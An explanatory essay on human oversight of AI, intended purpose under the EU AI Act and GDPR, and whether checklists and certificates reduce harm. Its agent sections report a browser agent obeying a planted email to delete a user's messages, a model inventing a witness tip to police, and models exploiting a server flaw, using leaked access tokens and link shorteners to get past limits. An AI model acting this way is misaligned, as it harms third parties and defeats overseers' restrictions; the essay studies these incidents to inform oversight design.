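Requiring human approval may cause harm if reviewers often miss errors. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examined 41 policies and found that they assumed people could oversee the algorithms, although the evidence suggested that people mostly could not. Green argues that such policies can make flawed systems look acceptable, because an agency can answer objections to an inaccurate or unfair algorithm by pointing out that a human makes the final decision. The public gets a false sense of security, and the agency and its supplier can avoid responsibility for the harm.

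A benefits office might want to buy software that wrongly refuses one applicant in ten. Hardly anyone would defend buying it to run without a human. Having an officer sign every refusal makes the purchase much easier to defend, even if the officer reverses only a few of the wrong ones. Green would require the office to justify using an algorithm for this purpose at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review that justification before the office could adopt the software.

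People who design oversight mostly accept the evidence behind this argument but still try to make oversight work. Gaube and colleagues, who cite Green, acknowledge that oversight may not be humanly possible in some situations and that bad design can create an illusion of control. They propose assigning named people to the task, training them, giving them time and tools, and documenting who watches what and who can intervene. They offer a template for this, but a completed template doesn't prove that the people named in it catch errors.

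Some direct evidence suggests that design can help people catch errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases alongside recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained serious planted errors. One group also learned how accurate ChatGPT had been on benchmark tests, and saw a traffic light for each case that combined the ratings of three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the uncertainty is wide, from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The traffic light was in effect a second opinion on where to look for errors, and it would be less useful if all three models made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

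The quality of the reviewer's job also matters. Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing students' conversations with an AI learning assistant. The tutors had to comment on at least five conversations a week, a light load compared with a clinic's, but they found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments made any difference. A filter that let them choose which conversations to read made the task more interesting, and they liked sharing findings with other tutors, but they remained unsure whether their comments mattered. The researchers concluded that a better interface could not solve this, because the tutors had no way to see their corrections change the assistant's behaviour.

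Bengio and colleagues also mention "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its staff depend too much on AI. The clinic could plant an error in 50 notes each month, count how many the doctors caught, and remove the rest before they did harm. The count would give the clinic a figure for *d* and some of the evidence that Green thinks agencies should have to produce.

### The Swedish mammography trial

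A hospital or agency can also test the whole arrangement against the way it worked before. Swedish researchers did this for breast cancer screening in a randomised trial called MASAI. They assigned 105,934 women to one of two procedures between April 2021 and December 2022 (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, *The Lancet*, 2026).

In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI-supported procedure, the system first gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. It also marked suspicious areas for them. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that this reduced reading work by 44%. If every reading counts equally, one radiologist must have read about nine in ten examinations alone.

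The researchers then counted interval cancers to find out which cancers each procedure had missed. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The AI group had 82 and the standard group had 93, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but chance could easily explain the difference, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did.

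The radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it, and this difference is less likely to be due to chance. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer received a normal result, so the radiologists with AI did not find more cancers by recalling more healthy women. The improvement held for invasive cancers, which can spread, but not for cancers still confined to where they began.

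People can benefit from AI on average while becoming worse at catching its errors, so these results are compatible with those of the readers who found only 39% of the cancers that an AI had missed. In an invented example, an AI system marks 90 of 100 cancers and misses ten. Without it, a radiologist might find 67 of the 90 and seven of the ten, for a total of 74. With it, the radiologist might find 78 of the 90 but only four of the ten, for a total of 82. A laboratory study of 150 examinations, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, also found that readers were better at telling cancers from healthy scans when they had AI support.

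The trial is strong evidence for one workflow that combined particular software, its rule for calling in another reader, its marks on the image, and radiologists who specialise in breast scans. It had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists contributed or how many of the AI's errors they caught. Part of the gain may have come from the AI catching errors that radiologists would have made. A hospital that bought a different program and asked one radiologist to approve its reports would meet the human approval criterion, but it could not use the Swedish results to estimate how many cancers it would miss.

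Working with AI may also make people worse at doing the task without it. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had fallen by 6% three months after they began working with it. A clinic that relies on doctors to notice when the AI fails or take over from it therefore has a reason to keep them in practice.

### What European law asks of the human

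Once the postponed rules apply, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Under Article 26, deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

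These duties cover most of what a reviewer needs, but they set no minimum time per decision and no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. The duty on automation bias may achieve the least, since 20 hours of training did not protect the doctors in Pakistan from it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the more general criticism that such frameworks describe what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether people can realistically do it at every decision.

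Article 22 of an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

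Because Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organisation could have an employee confirm each automated decision and then argue that the article does not apply. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this loophole on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-scoring agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied an unfavourable score. She asked the agency for her data and an explanation of the score. SCHUFA described in general terms how its scoring worked but withheld the details of the calculation as a trade secret, and said that it only supplied information while its customers made the decisions.

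The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It relied on the German court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. It also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the woman could have demanded an explanation only from the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court did not forbid credit scoring, and it left the German court to decide whether national law provided a valid exception.

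The ruling concerned a score that one company supplied to another, but its reasoning could plausibly apply to a benefits office that uses its own software. If officers follow the software's recommendation in 98 cases out of 100, their signatures may not count for much. But the agreement rate alone doesn't show whether they checked the cases, because officers who checked every one would also agree 98 times out of 100 if the software was right that often. To find out, someone would have to look at what the officers did when the software was wrong.

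### Agents that take many steps

An agent can take steps much faster than a person can check them. Suppose the clinic's agent takes 200 steps to process a day's referral letters. If a receptionist spends 15 seconds approving each step, the approvals take 50 minutes, and the agent may save no time.

Small error rates also accumulate over many steps. If each step has a residual error rate of *e*(1 − *d*) and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one wrong step takes effect in *n* steps is

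1 − (1 − *e*(1 − *d*))ⁿ.

Suppose 1% of steps are wrong. If the receptionist catches 80% of the errors, at least one still gets through on about a third of days. That rises to about 63% of days if the receptionist catches half of them, and about 87% with no checking.

Half may be optimistic. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who face a stream of permission requests stop paying attention to what they approve. The receptionist would have to follow the agent's plan, judge each action and foresee its consequences while using the agent to get their own work done. Experienced programmers who supervise coding agents take shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that people who supervise agents for a long time lose the skills to do it. Their paper is a position paper that draws partly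 on older research into automation, so it gives good reason to expect this problem with agents but does not measure its size.

Faas and colleagues propose that developers interrupt the user at a few well-chosen points and build screens that help people regain their understanding of what the agent is doing. They also propose that employers teach staff to recognise fatigue, rotate them through the task and keep their professional skills in use. They expect more organisations to review agents' logs after the fact, since this allows a few people to cover far more activity. But a later review can't call back a file that the agent has already sent to a stranger.

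The clinic could instead limit what the agent can do without permission. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes access control, which governs the data a system can reach, from action control, which governs what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do. The agent could search the calendar and propose appointments without approval, because staff can easily undo a wrong booking. It would need approval to send a patient's file outside the clinic. If only three of the day's 200 steps needed approval, the receptionist could spend two minutes on each and finish in six.

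This arrangement would also give the clinic a chance to stop an agent hijacking, but the receptionist would have to see the file and the recipient's address, because a hijacked agent might describe the message as a routine reply to the hospital.

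## Does a stated purpose limit what an application can do?

The clinic's receptionist has to watch for hijacked messages only because the agent can send files. The agent's purpose is to book appointments, which doesn't require sending a patient's file to anyone. If the supplier had left out the ability to send files, someone could still plant a request for a patient's file in a referral letter, but the agent couldn't send the file.

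A stated purpose limits what an application does only if the software lacks the means to do anything else. An organisation that approves an application for its purpose may mean that the purpose is beneficial, narrow or enforced. For a clinic's scheduling application, "helps patients get appointments sooner" describes a benefit, and "reads referral letters and proposes appointment times" describes a narrow task. The clinic could write both on its approval form without changing the code.

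### Two labels and a chatbot

Suppose the clinic buys a program that examines photographs of moles and labels each one "urgent" or "routine". It can make only two kinds of error, labeling an urgent mole routine or a routine mole urgent. A tester can estimate how often each happens by running the program on enough photographs of moles that doctors have already diagnosed. Even an attacker who tampers with a photograph can only get a label out of the program.

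The clinic also puts a general chatbot on its website and instructs it to discuss only diabetes. Its model writes answers in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If it can choose from 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000⁵⁰⁰, or 10²⁵⁰⁰, possible answers that are 500 tokens long. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the rest include poems, legal advice and a wrong dose of insulin. The instruction is only more text for the model to process, so it makes most of these less likely but doesn't rule any of them out. Staying on the subject wouldn't make the chatbot safe either, because an answer about diabetes could still give the wrong dose of insulin.

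The mole program will label a photograph of a carpet "routine", and nothing in it stops an insurer from running applicants' photographs through it. Restricting the outputs limits the kinds of harm the software can do by itself, but not how often it is wrong or how people use its answers.

Developers can restrict an application's inputs, outputs, tools and permissions. For the booking agent, that might look like this:

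| What the clinic restricts | Restriction | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Letters only from hospitals the clinic knows | A stranger's letter reaching the agent | Planted text in a known hospital's letter |
| Outputs | A patient number and a free slot, with no other text | Messages of any kind | The wrong patient or the wrong week |
| Tools | A calendar but no email | Sending files | A calendar full of useless bookings |
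| Permissions | Access to one patient's record at a time | Copying the whole database | Misreading that one record |

Restrictions like these are harder to apply to an agent with a broad purpose. An agent that browses the web for its user needs to click, type and send, which are the same abilities an attacker wants. *Anthropic's auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns* (2025) reports that Anthropic tested its browser agent with 123 cases covering 29 kinds of attack. Without safety measures, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one, the agent read an email telling it to delete the user's messages for "mailbox hygiene", and it deleted them without asking. Anthropic added permissions for individual sites, blocked some categories of site, and made the agent ask before publishing, making purchases or sharing personal data. With its defences in place, the company measured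 a success rate of 11.2%. These figures come from an early version of the product, but they suggest how much risk can remain when an agent has to keep most of its abilities.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked it to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, including one about the murder that had a form for tips. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model wrote that it "may have information regarding this case" and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, though the page didn't describe a suspect.

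Anthropic had a harmless purpose and had also told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The tip form required no login or account and cost nothing, and the model left the optional name and contact fields blank. The instructions did not prohibit submitting forms. Most people would probably call a false witness statement "destructive", but that is an interpretation, and nothing outside the model enforced it.

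In PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police*, a law professor argues that instructions to an agent are never complete. A human worker with the same instructions would have known not to invent an eyewitness account, but the model treated them as the only limits on its behaviour. The stated purpose even made the mistake more likely, because on a page with a form, filling it in is the obvious example task. Based on the test records, Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone.

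The tip did no known harm, because the police website's system marked it as spam and no detective received it. But that safeguard was the police's own, and they didn't explain why it had worked. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, who called the delay "unacceptable". The PhillyVoice article points out that if agents carried out a million tasks a day, a mistake made once in 10,000 tasks would happen about 100 times a day.

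Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this incident and several others, and Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* summarises them. In another test, Haiku 4.5 had explicit instructions to stop before submitting a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page. An unreleased research model was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form, but it submitted the real one when the copy failed to load or when it closed the copy by accident.

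Other models got past obstacles to finish their work. When Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error in a university's public analysis tool, it used a flaw in the server's software to run commands there and complete the calculations. Claude Mythos 5 wanted data that a local government charges for, so it found working access tokens in a file that the government's property map sends to browsers and queried the map's server directly. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. The company considers the real-world impact minimal and the incidents much less severe than the cybersecurity ones it had reported in July and September. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own models, though the police account of the false tip is consistent with it.

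Even a technical limit can have gaps. Anthropic restricted the length of web addresses that some of its page-fetching tools would accept, partly to block injection attacks. Several models got around this by using free link-shortening services, since the limit applied to the length of the address and not to which pages the model could reach.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic afterwards cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Better training might have made Haiku 4.5 less inclined to invent a witness, while a model with no connection can't send a tip however it interprets its instructions. But testers learn less about how an agent will behave on the live web if they test it without access. Centrum.cz's *Claude si vymyslel svědka vraždy a poslal tip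 filadelfské policii* notes that OpenAI recommends letting isolated agents communicate only with approved addresses, and that Google's design for browser agents has the user confirm before the agent sends a form. A list of approved addresses that left out the police site would have stopped the tip, as would a user who read the form before confirming.

### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, many of a company's duties depend on an AI system's intended purpose. The Act defines this as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as set out in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The same software can therefore fall into different classes. A company has almost no duties for a camera that takes a picture when everyone smiles. The same smile detector is high-risk if a shop uses it to infer customers' moods, and illegal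 if a call centre uses it to infer whether its staff are happy.

| Class | Example | Main consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Inferring employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons | Nobody may sell or use the system for this | February 2025; 2 December 2026 for the newest bans |
| High-risk, listed in Annex III | Ranking job applicants | Risk management, documentation, human oversight and other duties | 2 December 2027 |
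| High-risk, part of a regulated product under Annex I | Diagnostic software that needs outside approval as a medical device | Similar duties, alongside the rules for the product | 2 August 2028 |
| Exempt under Article 6(3) | Finding duplicate job applications | The provider must document why the system is exempt | 2 December 2027 |
| Everything else | A spam filter | Few duties, apart from any disclosure under Article 50 | – |

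A provider can't always escape a prohibition by describing a system's purpose differently. For example, the ban on manipulative techniques covers systems that seriously distort people's behaviour, even if that was not the objective. The newest bans cover systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

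Annex III lists high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) stresses that not every AI system in those sectors is high-risk. For example, the list covers an employer's program for ranking applicants but not its program for booking meeting rooms.

Article 6(3) exempts some systems that would otherwise be on the list, if they pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and are intended for at least one of four kinds of task. The first is a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate job applications. The second is improving work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a rejection letter. The third is detecting when someone's decisions, such as a manager's, depart from their usual pattern, as long as the system doesn't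 replace or influence that person's assessment without proper human review. The fourth is a preparatory task, such as translating CVs before a recruiter reads them.

The exemption doesn't apply if the system materially influences the outcome of a decision, and a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their performance at work. A program that scores applicants therefore can't qualify as "preparatory" merely because a recruiter reads the scores afterwards.

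However, the provider makes the initial judgement about its own system, and a preparatory task can decide a case. If a program meant only to translate turns "managed a team of twelve" into "worked in a team of twelve", the recruiter may reject the applicant without suspecting the translation.

The table uses the postponed high-risk dates from the July amendment, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* summarises. Most systems already on the market before those dates have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities have to comply in any case, but not until August 2030, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). A benefits office could therefore buy software today for a purpose classed as high-risk and have more than three years before most of these duties applied to it.

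### The purpose of the data

Data protection law uses "purpose" for a different rule, called purpose limitation. Article 5 of the GDPR requires organisations to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and not to process it further in a way that is incompatible with them.

Suppose a Belgian clinic records appointments so that a scribe can write the notes, and the supplier later asks to use the recordings to train a program that predicts which patients will pay for private treatment. Under the GDPR, unless the patients consent or a law allows it, the clinic has to consider how closely the new purpose relates to the original one, the context in which it collected the recordings, how sensitive they are, how the new use could affect patients, and what safeguards there would be. Health data also has extra protection, and the supplier's proposed use seems very unlikely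 to meet these requirements. The GDPR does treat scientific research and statistics as compatible with the original purpose if there are suitable safeguards.

Under the AI Act, the provider states a system's intended purpose. The GDPR's purpose limitation applies to data, and the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, here the clinic, is responsible for complying with it. A scribe that invents a symptom is still using the recording for the purpose the patient was told about, so the invention may breach the GDPR's separate principle of accuracy but not purpose limitation. The program for predicting private treatment could be unlawful even if its predictions were perfect.

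Purpose limitation is also a rule that people and organisations can break. To enforce it technically, the clinic could delete each recording after the doctor approves the note. The supplier would then have nothing to reuse, but nobody could check the recording for a remark about chest pain that was missing from the note.

### Uses nobody planned

Engineers who build self-driving cars specify the conditions in which a car should be able to drive itself, such as on motorways, in daylight and below a certain speed. They can search this "operational design domain" systematically for weak points. In *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*, Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) consider it practically impossible to write an equivalent description for a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. Developers instead compare such models on benchmarks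 for particular kinds of task. The context of use is just as hard to define, so nobody can list in advance everyone a model might harm or how.

An organisation can reduce the problem by approving one application at a time, but staff find new uses for the applications they have. The clinic might give its receptionist a general assistant for polishing letters. A patient phones to ask whether two medicines are safe together, and because both doctors are busy, the receptionist asks the assistant. The answer is good, so next time the receptionist doesn't look for a doctor first. Within a few months the clinic is routinely using the assistant to give advice on drug interactions, which nobody approved or tested it for.

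This kind of drift occurred in Wisconsin courts with a much older sort of software. COMPAS is a statistical program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the state's Supreme Court acknowledged that COMPAS was developed to help the corrections department with decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing. Judges had nevertheless begun to see its scores when they sentenced people. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) describes the case of Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. The lawyers had agreed on a year in a county jail, but the judge saw Zilly's scores and imposed two years in state prison. At an appeal hearing in 2013, COMPAS's creator, Tim Brennan, testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. The judge then reduced the sentence to 18 months and said that he would probably have given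 that sentence originally if he had not seen the scores.

The Supreme Court let judges keep consulting the scores, with a written warning about their limits, but barred them from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. None of this required changing COMPAS. The score was in a report that judges were already reading. Testing how well it predicted reoffending would not have shown whether it was a fair basis for a sentence.

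The AI Act partly addresses drift from a system's intended purpose. Providers of high-risk systems will have to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on a provider's duties. That may deter a company from deliberately turning a general chatbot into a recruitment tool, but it is less likely to help with the receptionist, who hasn't decided to change the system's purpose.

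Suppliers can also restrict uses by contract, though customers may resist. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic refused to give the US Department of War full access to its models because it objected to language that would have allowed their use for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk", which limited how defence contractors and military agencies could use its products. A developer that publishes its model's weights has less leverage, since it can't cut off a customer who already has a copy.

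### Why testers need a purpose

A stated purpose doesn't restrain the software, but it is still a useful criterion, because without one nobody can say who might be harmed, how badly, or what a good test result would be. Mock and colleagues note that software that recognises people in front of a self-driving car has to be more reliable than software that recommends purchases in a web shop. Fairness matters a great deal when a bank automates its lending and usually much less when a factory inspects its products. These requirements depend on what the application is for, even when the technology is the same.

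Suppose 20 of the clinic's 1,000 patients have a melanoma, and its mole program labels two of those melanomas "routine". (These figures are invented.) If the clinic sees urgent patients this week and everyone else within a month, those two people wait about three weeks longer than they should. If the clinic sends everyone labeled "routine" home without an appointment, they leave with an untreated cancer. If the clinic uses the program only to let medical students practice on old photographs, the same two errors harm no patient.

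The purpose also determines which photographs belong in the test. Specialists take sharp, well-lit pictures of moles that a family doctor has already found worrying. Patients of every skin colour will send blurred phone pictures from home, mostly of harmless moles. A program that misses one melanoma in ten in the specialists' pictures might miss three in ten in the patients' own. A tester who knew only that the program was meant to recognise melanomas would not know which set to use.

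## Do checklists and certificates reduce harm in practice?

Few clinics have enough photographs of diagnosed moles to properly test a program that assesses them, but any clinic can fill in a checklist or ask the supplier for a certificate. Researchers have hardly begun to measure whether these steps prevent harm from AI. They have better evidence from surgery, where hospitals count deaths, and from the early web, where companies sold seals of trustworthiness to websites.

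### Eight hospitals

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items. The operating team goes through them aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. They confirm, for instance, that they have the right patient, that everyone knows about any allergies and that no sponge is missing.

In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) followed patients at eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania, 3,733 of them before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The in-hospital death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

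The study had no control group, so other changes in those months could have contributed to the improvement. Haynes and colleagues kept the study under a year to limit this, and the improvement remained when they excluded any one hospital. They could not rule out the Hawthorne effect, in which people work better because they know they are being studied, though the results did not depend on whether an observer was in the room.

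How the checklist helped is also unclear. The share of patients who received all six basic precautions the researchers tracked rose from 34% to 57%, and many more patients got their antibiotics at the right time. But one hospital took all six precautions for 94% of its patients both before and after adopting the checklist, and its complication rate still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The team discussion the checklist prompted may have mattered more there than the items on it, since none of the eight hospitals had held formal team briefings before. Or the staff may have been more careful during the study.

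### Ontario makes hospitals report

In July 2010 Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations in the three months before each hospital adopted its checklist with those in the three months after, covering about 215,000 operations at 101 hospitals. After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk of death fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so the checklists may have helped a little but did not come close to halving deaths.

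One explanation is that staff ticked the boxes without doing the work. The hospitals measured their own compliance and reported at least 98% from mid-2010 onwards. Lucian Leape of Harvard doubted those figures in an editorial, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where the list was compulsory but staff fully completed it for only 39% of operations. Deaths fell only among the patients with complete lists. Staff may have skipped items when a patient was already in serious trouble, so this is weaker evidence for using the list properly than it looks.

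Training may have made a difference too. Most of the other studies that found large improvements had combined the checklist with extensive team training. Ontario didn't require such training, although 97 of its 101 hospitals ran some kind of programme to introduce the checklist. Ontario's patients also had less to gain, since about 60% went home the same day, compared with about 10% in the earlier study. This difference in patients can't be the whole explanation, because deaths did not fall significantly among inpatients or emergency patients either.

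The data may be at fault, because Urbach and colleagues identified complications from administrative records, which is less reliable than following each patient. A commentary published by Longwoods objected to the study's methods and conclusions, though some of its authors had helped to introduce the checklist in Canada. The earlier studies may also have exaggerated the benefit, because hospitals are more likely to publish successes than failures.

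The Ontario results could mean either that staff used a good checklist badly or that the checklist itself does little. They show that a government can get nearly perfect compliance figures without a clear improvement in patient outcomes.

### Seals that attracted the wrong websites

A further problem with certificates is that organisations choose whether to apply for them. TRUSTe, the best-known certifier of websites in the 2000s, let approved sites display its seal. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined about half a million popular websites using data from the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software filled in sites' forms to measure how much junk mail followed, and installed their downloads to check for spyware. By this measure, 5.4% of the sites with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy, more than double the 2.5% rate among sites without it.

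Economists call the mechanism adverse selection. Visitors who can't tell whether a site will misuse their email address look for a sign that it won't. TRUSTe relied mostly on applicants' own assessments, so a bad site could get the seal about as easily as a good one. A site that makes its money from unwanted advertising also has more reason to apply, because it gains more from looking respectable than a well-known shop that already has customers. TRUSTe earned a fee only when it certified a site, so it had little short-term reason to be strict. The seal can stay profitable for years if visitors are slow to notice that it no longer identifies trustworthy sites.

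Edelman uses Bayes' rule to work out when a seal is informative. Let *t* mean that a site is trustworthy and *s* that it has the seal. The probability that a site with the seal is trustworthy is

P(*t* | *s*) = P(*s* | *t*) P(*t*) / [P(*s* | *t*) P(*t*) + P(*s* | not *t*) P(not *t*)].

This is higher than P(*t*), the probability for sites in general, only if P(*s* | *t*) is greater than P(*s* | not *t*), meaning that trustworthy sites are more likely to have the seal than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, about 17 in 10,000 trustworthy sites had it, compared with about 38 in 10,000 untrustworthy ones, so a rational visitor should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

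The share of TRUSTe's members that were untrustworthy rose gradually, from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. These figures are approximate because Edelman had to judge the earlier members by their later behaviour.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion when an early version of the study appeared, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful one had to change its policies, practices or website first. Even if true, this wouldn't contradict Edelman, since a site can improve its privacy policy and still be worse than average. TRUSTe's rules also didn't limit how much email a site could send, which SiteAdvisor measured. The seal and the test therefore assessed partly different things, though few visitors would have known that. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which is a reason for some caution.

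BBBOnLine, a stricter competitor, did better. In the data, 284 of its 287 certified sites (99%) were trustworthy, although its advantage was not statistically significant once Edelman controlled for site popularity and type. BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail, which was slow, and it had issued only 631 certificates when it stopped accepting new applicants.

### What an AI certificate attests

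An AI supplier may present the result of a questionnaire, an audit or a test as evidence that its product is safe.

| Kind of evidence | What someone examined | What a good result attests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The organisation's own answers | Somebody considered the questions and answered them favourably | Whether the answers are true |
| Management-system certificate | Policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and records | The organisation manages its AI as the standard requires | How often a particular application is wrong |
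| Product test | The behaviour of one version of an application | It reached a certain level under the conditions of the test | How it behaves after an update or in another setting |

Suppose the Ontario clinic spends half an hour on an online self-assessment that turns its answers into an "AI safety level". The clinic reports whether humans can override the scribe, whether the scribe's purpose and limits are clear, and whether anyone has tested it with benchmarks or simulated attacks. It can also tick a box to say the application is "safe". The clinic gets credit for testing the scribe but doesn't have to report the results, so it would receive the same score whether one note in 100 or one in 10,000 was missing an allergy. Calling that score a safety level is misleading because the assessment doesn't measure the scribe's behaviour. The questions might still remind the clinic to find out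 who can switch the scribe off, and a list of suggested improvements would be useful.

The main certificate for managing AI is based on ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that the international bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023. It covers AI management systems, which are the policies, objectives and processes by which an organisation develops or uses AI. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), the standard contains 38 controls under nine objectives. Certification is voluntary and typically lasts three years, with an audit every year.

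An auditor might find that a scribe's supplier has a procedure for testing new versions, a person responsible for it and records of the results. These could well reduce errors. But the standard doesn't set a maximum error rate for scribes, so a certified supplier could sell one that often leaves out allergies. The ISO/IEC (2025) rules require certifiers to state on each certificate that it "does not authorize the labelling of products, processes and services". A company that wants a mark on its product needs a separate product scheme, although the certifier can reuse the management audit for it.

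The marketing is easier to misread. The certification company DNV says in *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* that a certificate "demonstrates your commitment to safe, responsible and ethical" AI. This is consistent with the rules because it describes a commitment rather than a test result, but a hurried buyer may remember only the word "safe".

European law makes the same distinction. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that the standard focuses on organisational practices, while the AI Act focuses on individual systems and product safety. Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of a certified medical AI company. Its certificate helps with the quality management that the Act requires, but it doesn't determine the risk class of the company's software or replace the required assessment by an outside body. ISO/IEC 42001 is also not one of the "harmonised" European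 standards, which European committees are still drafting. A company that follows harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the law.

Self-assessment can involve more than answering a questionnaire. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer with detailed criteria for the technical characteristics of a single application. A company that worked through the catalogue and collected the evidence might know more about its product's failures than one with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but outsiders would have to take its word for the results.

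The rules for ISO/IEC 42001 avoid some of TRUSTe's weaknesses. Certifiers must send qualified auditors, may not consult for the companies they certify, and must refuse to audit a company that withholds information they need. But companies still choose whether to apply, and those that do pay the certifier. Finding out whether certified AI suppliers have safer products than uncertified ones would require data like Edelman's.

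### What researchers have measured in AI

No research preprint from 2025 or 2026 appears to link an AI checklist or certificate to the amount of harm people suffered. Such results may exist elsewhere, for example inside companies. Harm from an AI scribe is harder to count than deaths after surgery, because it may appear long after the error.

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Of these, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments, so they are good evidence of how people use checklists and what they think of them, but weak evidence of whether the products became safer. In the recent studies, data scientists and product managers had adapted checklists to their own work, which they rarely did in the early ones. Practitioners also worried that, without enough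 time and staff, the work would become a "check-the-box" exercise. More than 100 of the studies described tools and guidelines that were too abstract for development work.

*CORTEX* (2025) mentions two studies, in logistics and clinical settings, that reported benefits for resilience, reputation and customer trust after organisations adopted ISO/IEC 42001. Greater trust is welcome if the products deserve it, but it doesn't show that they do. TRUSTe's customers also reported that its seal built confidence.

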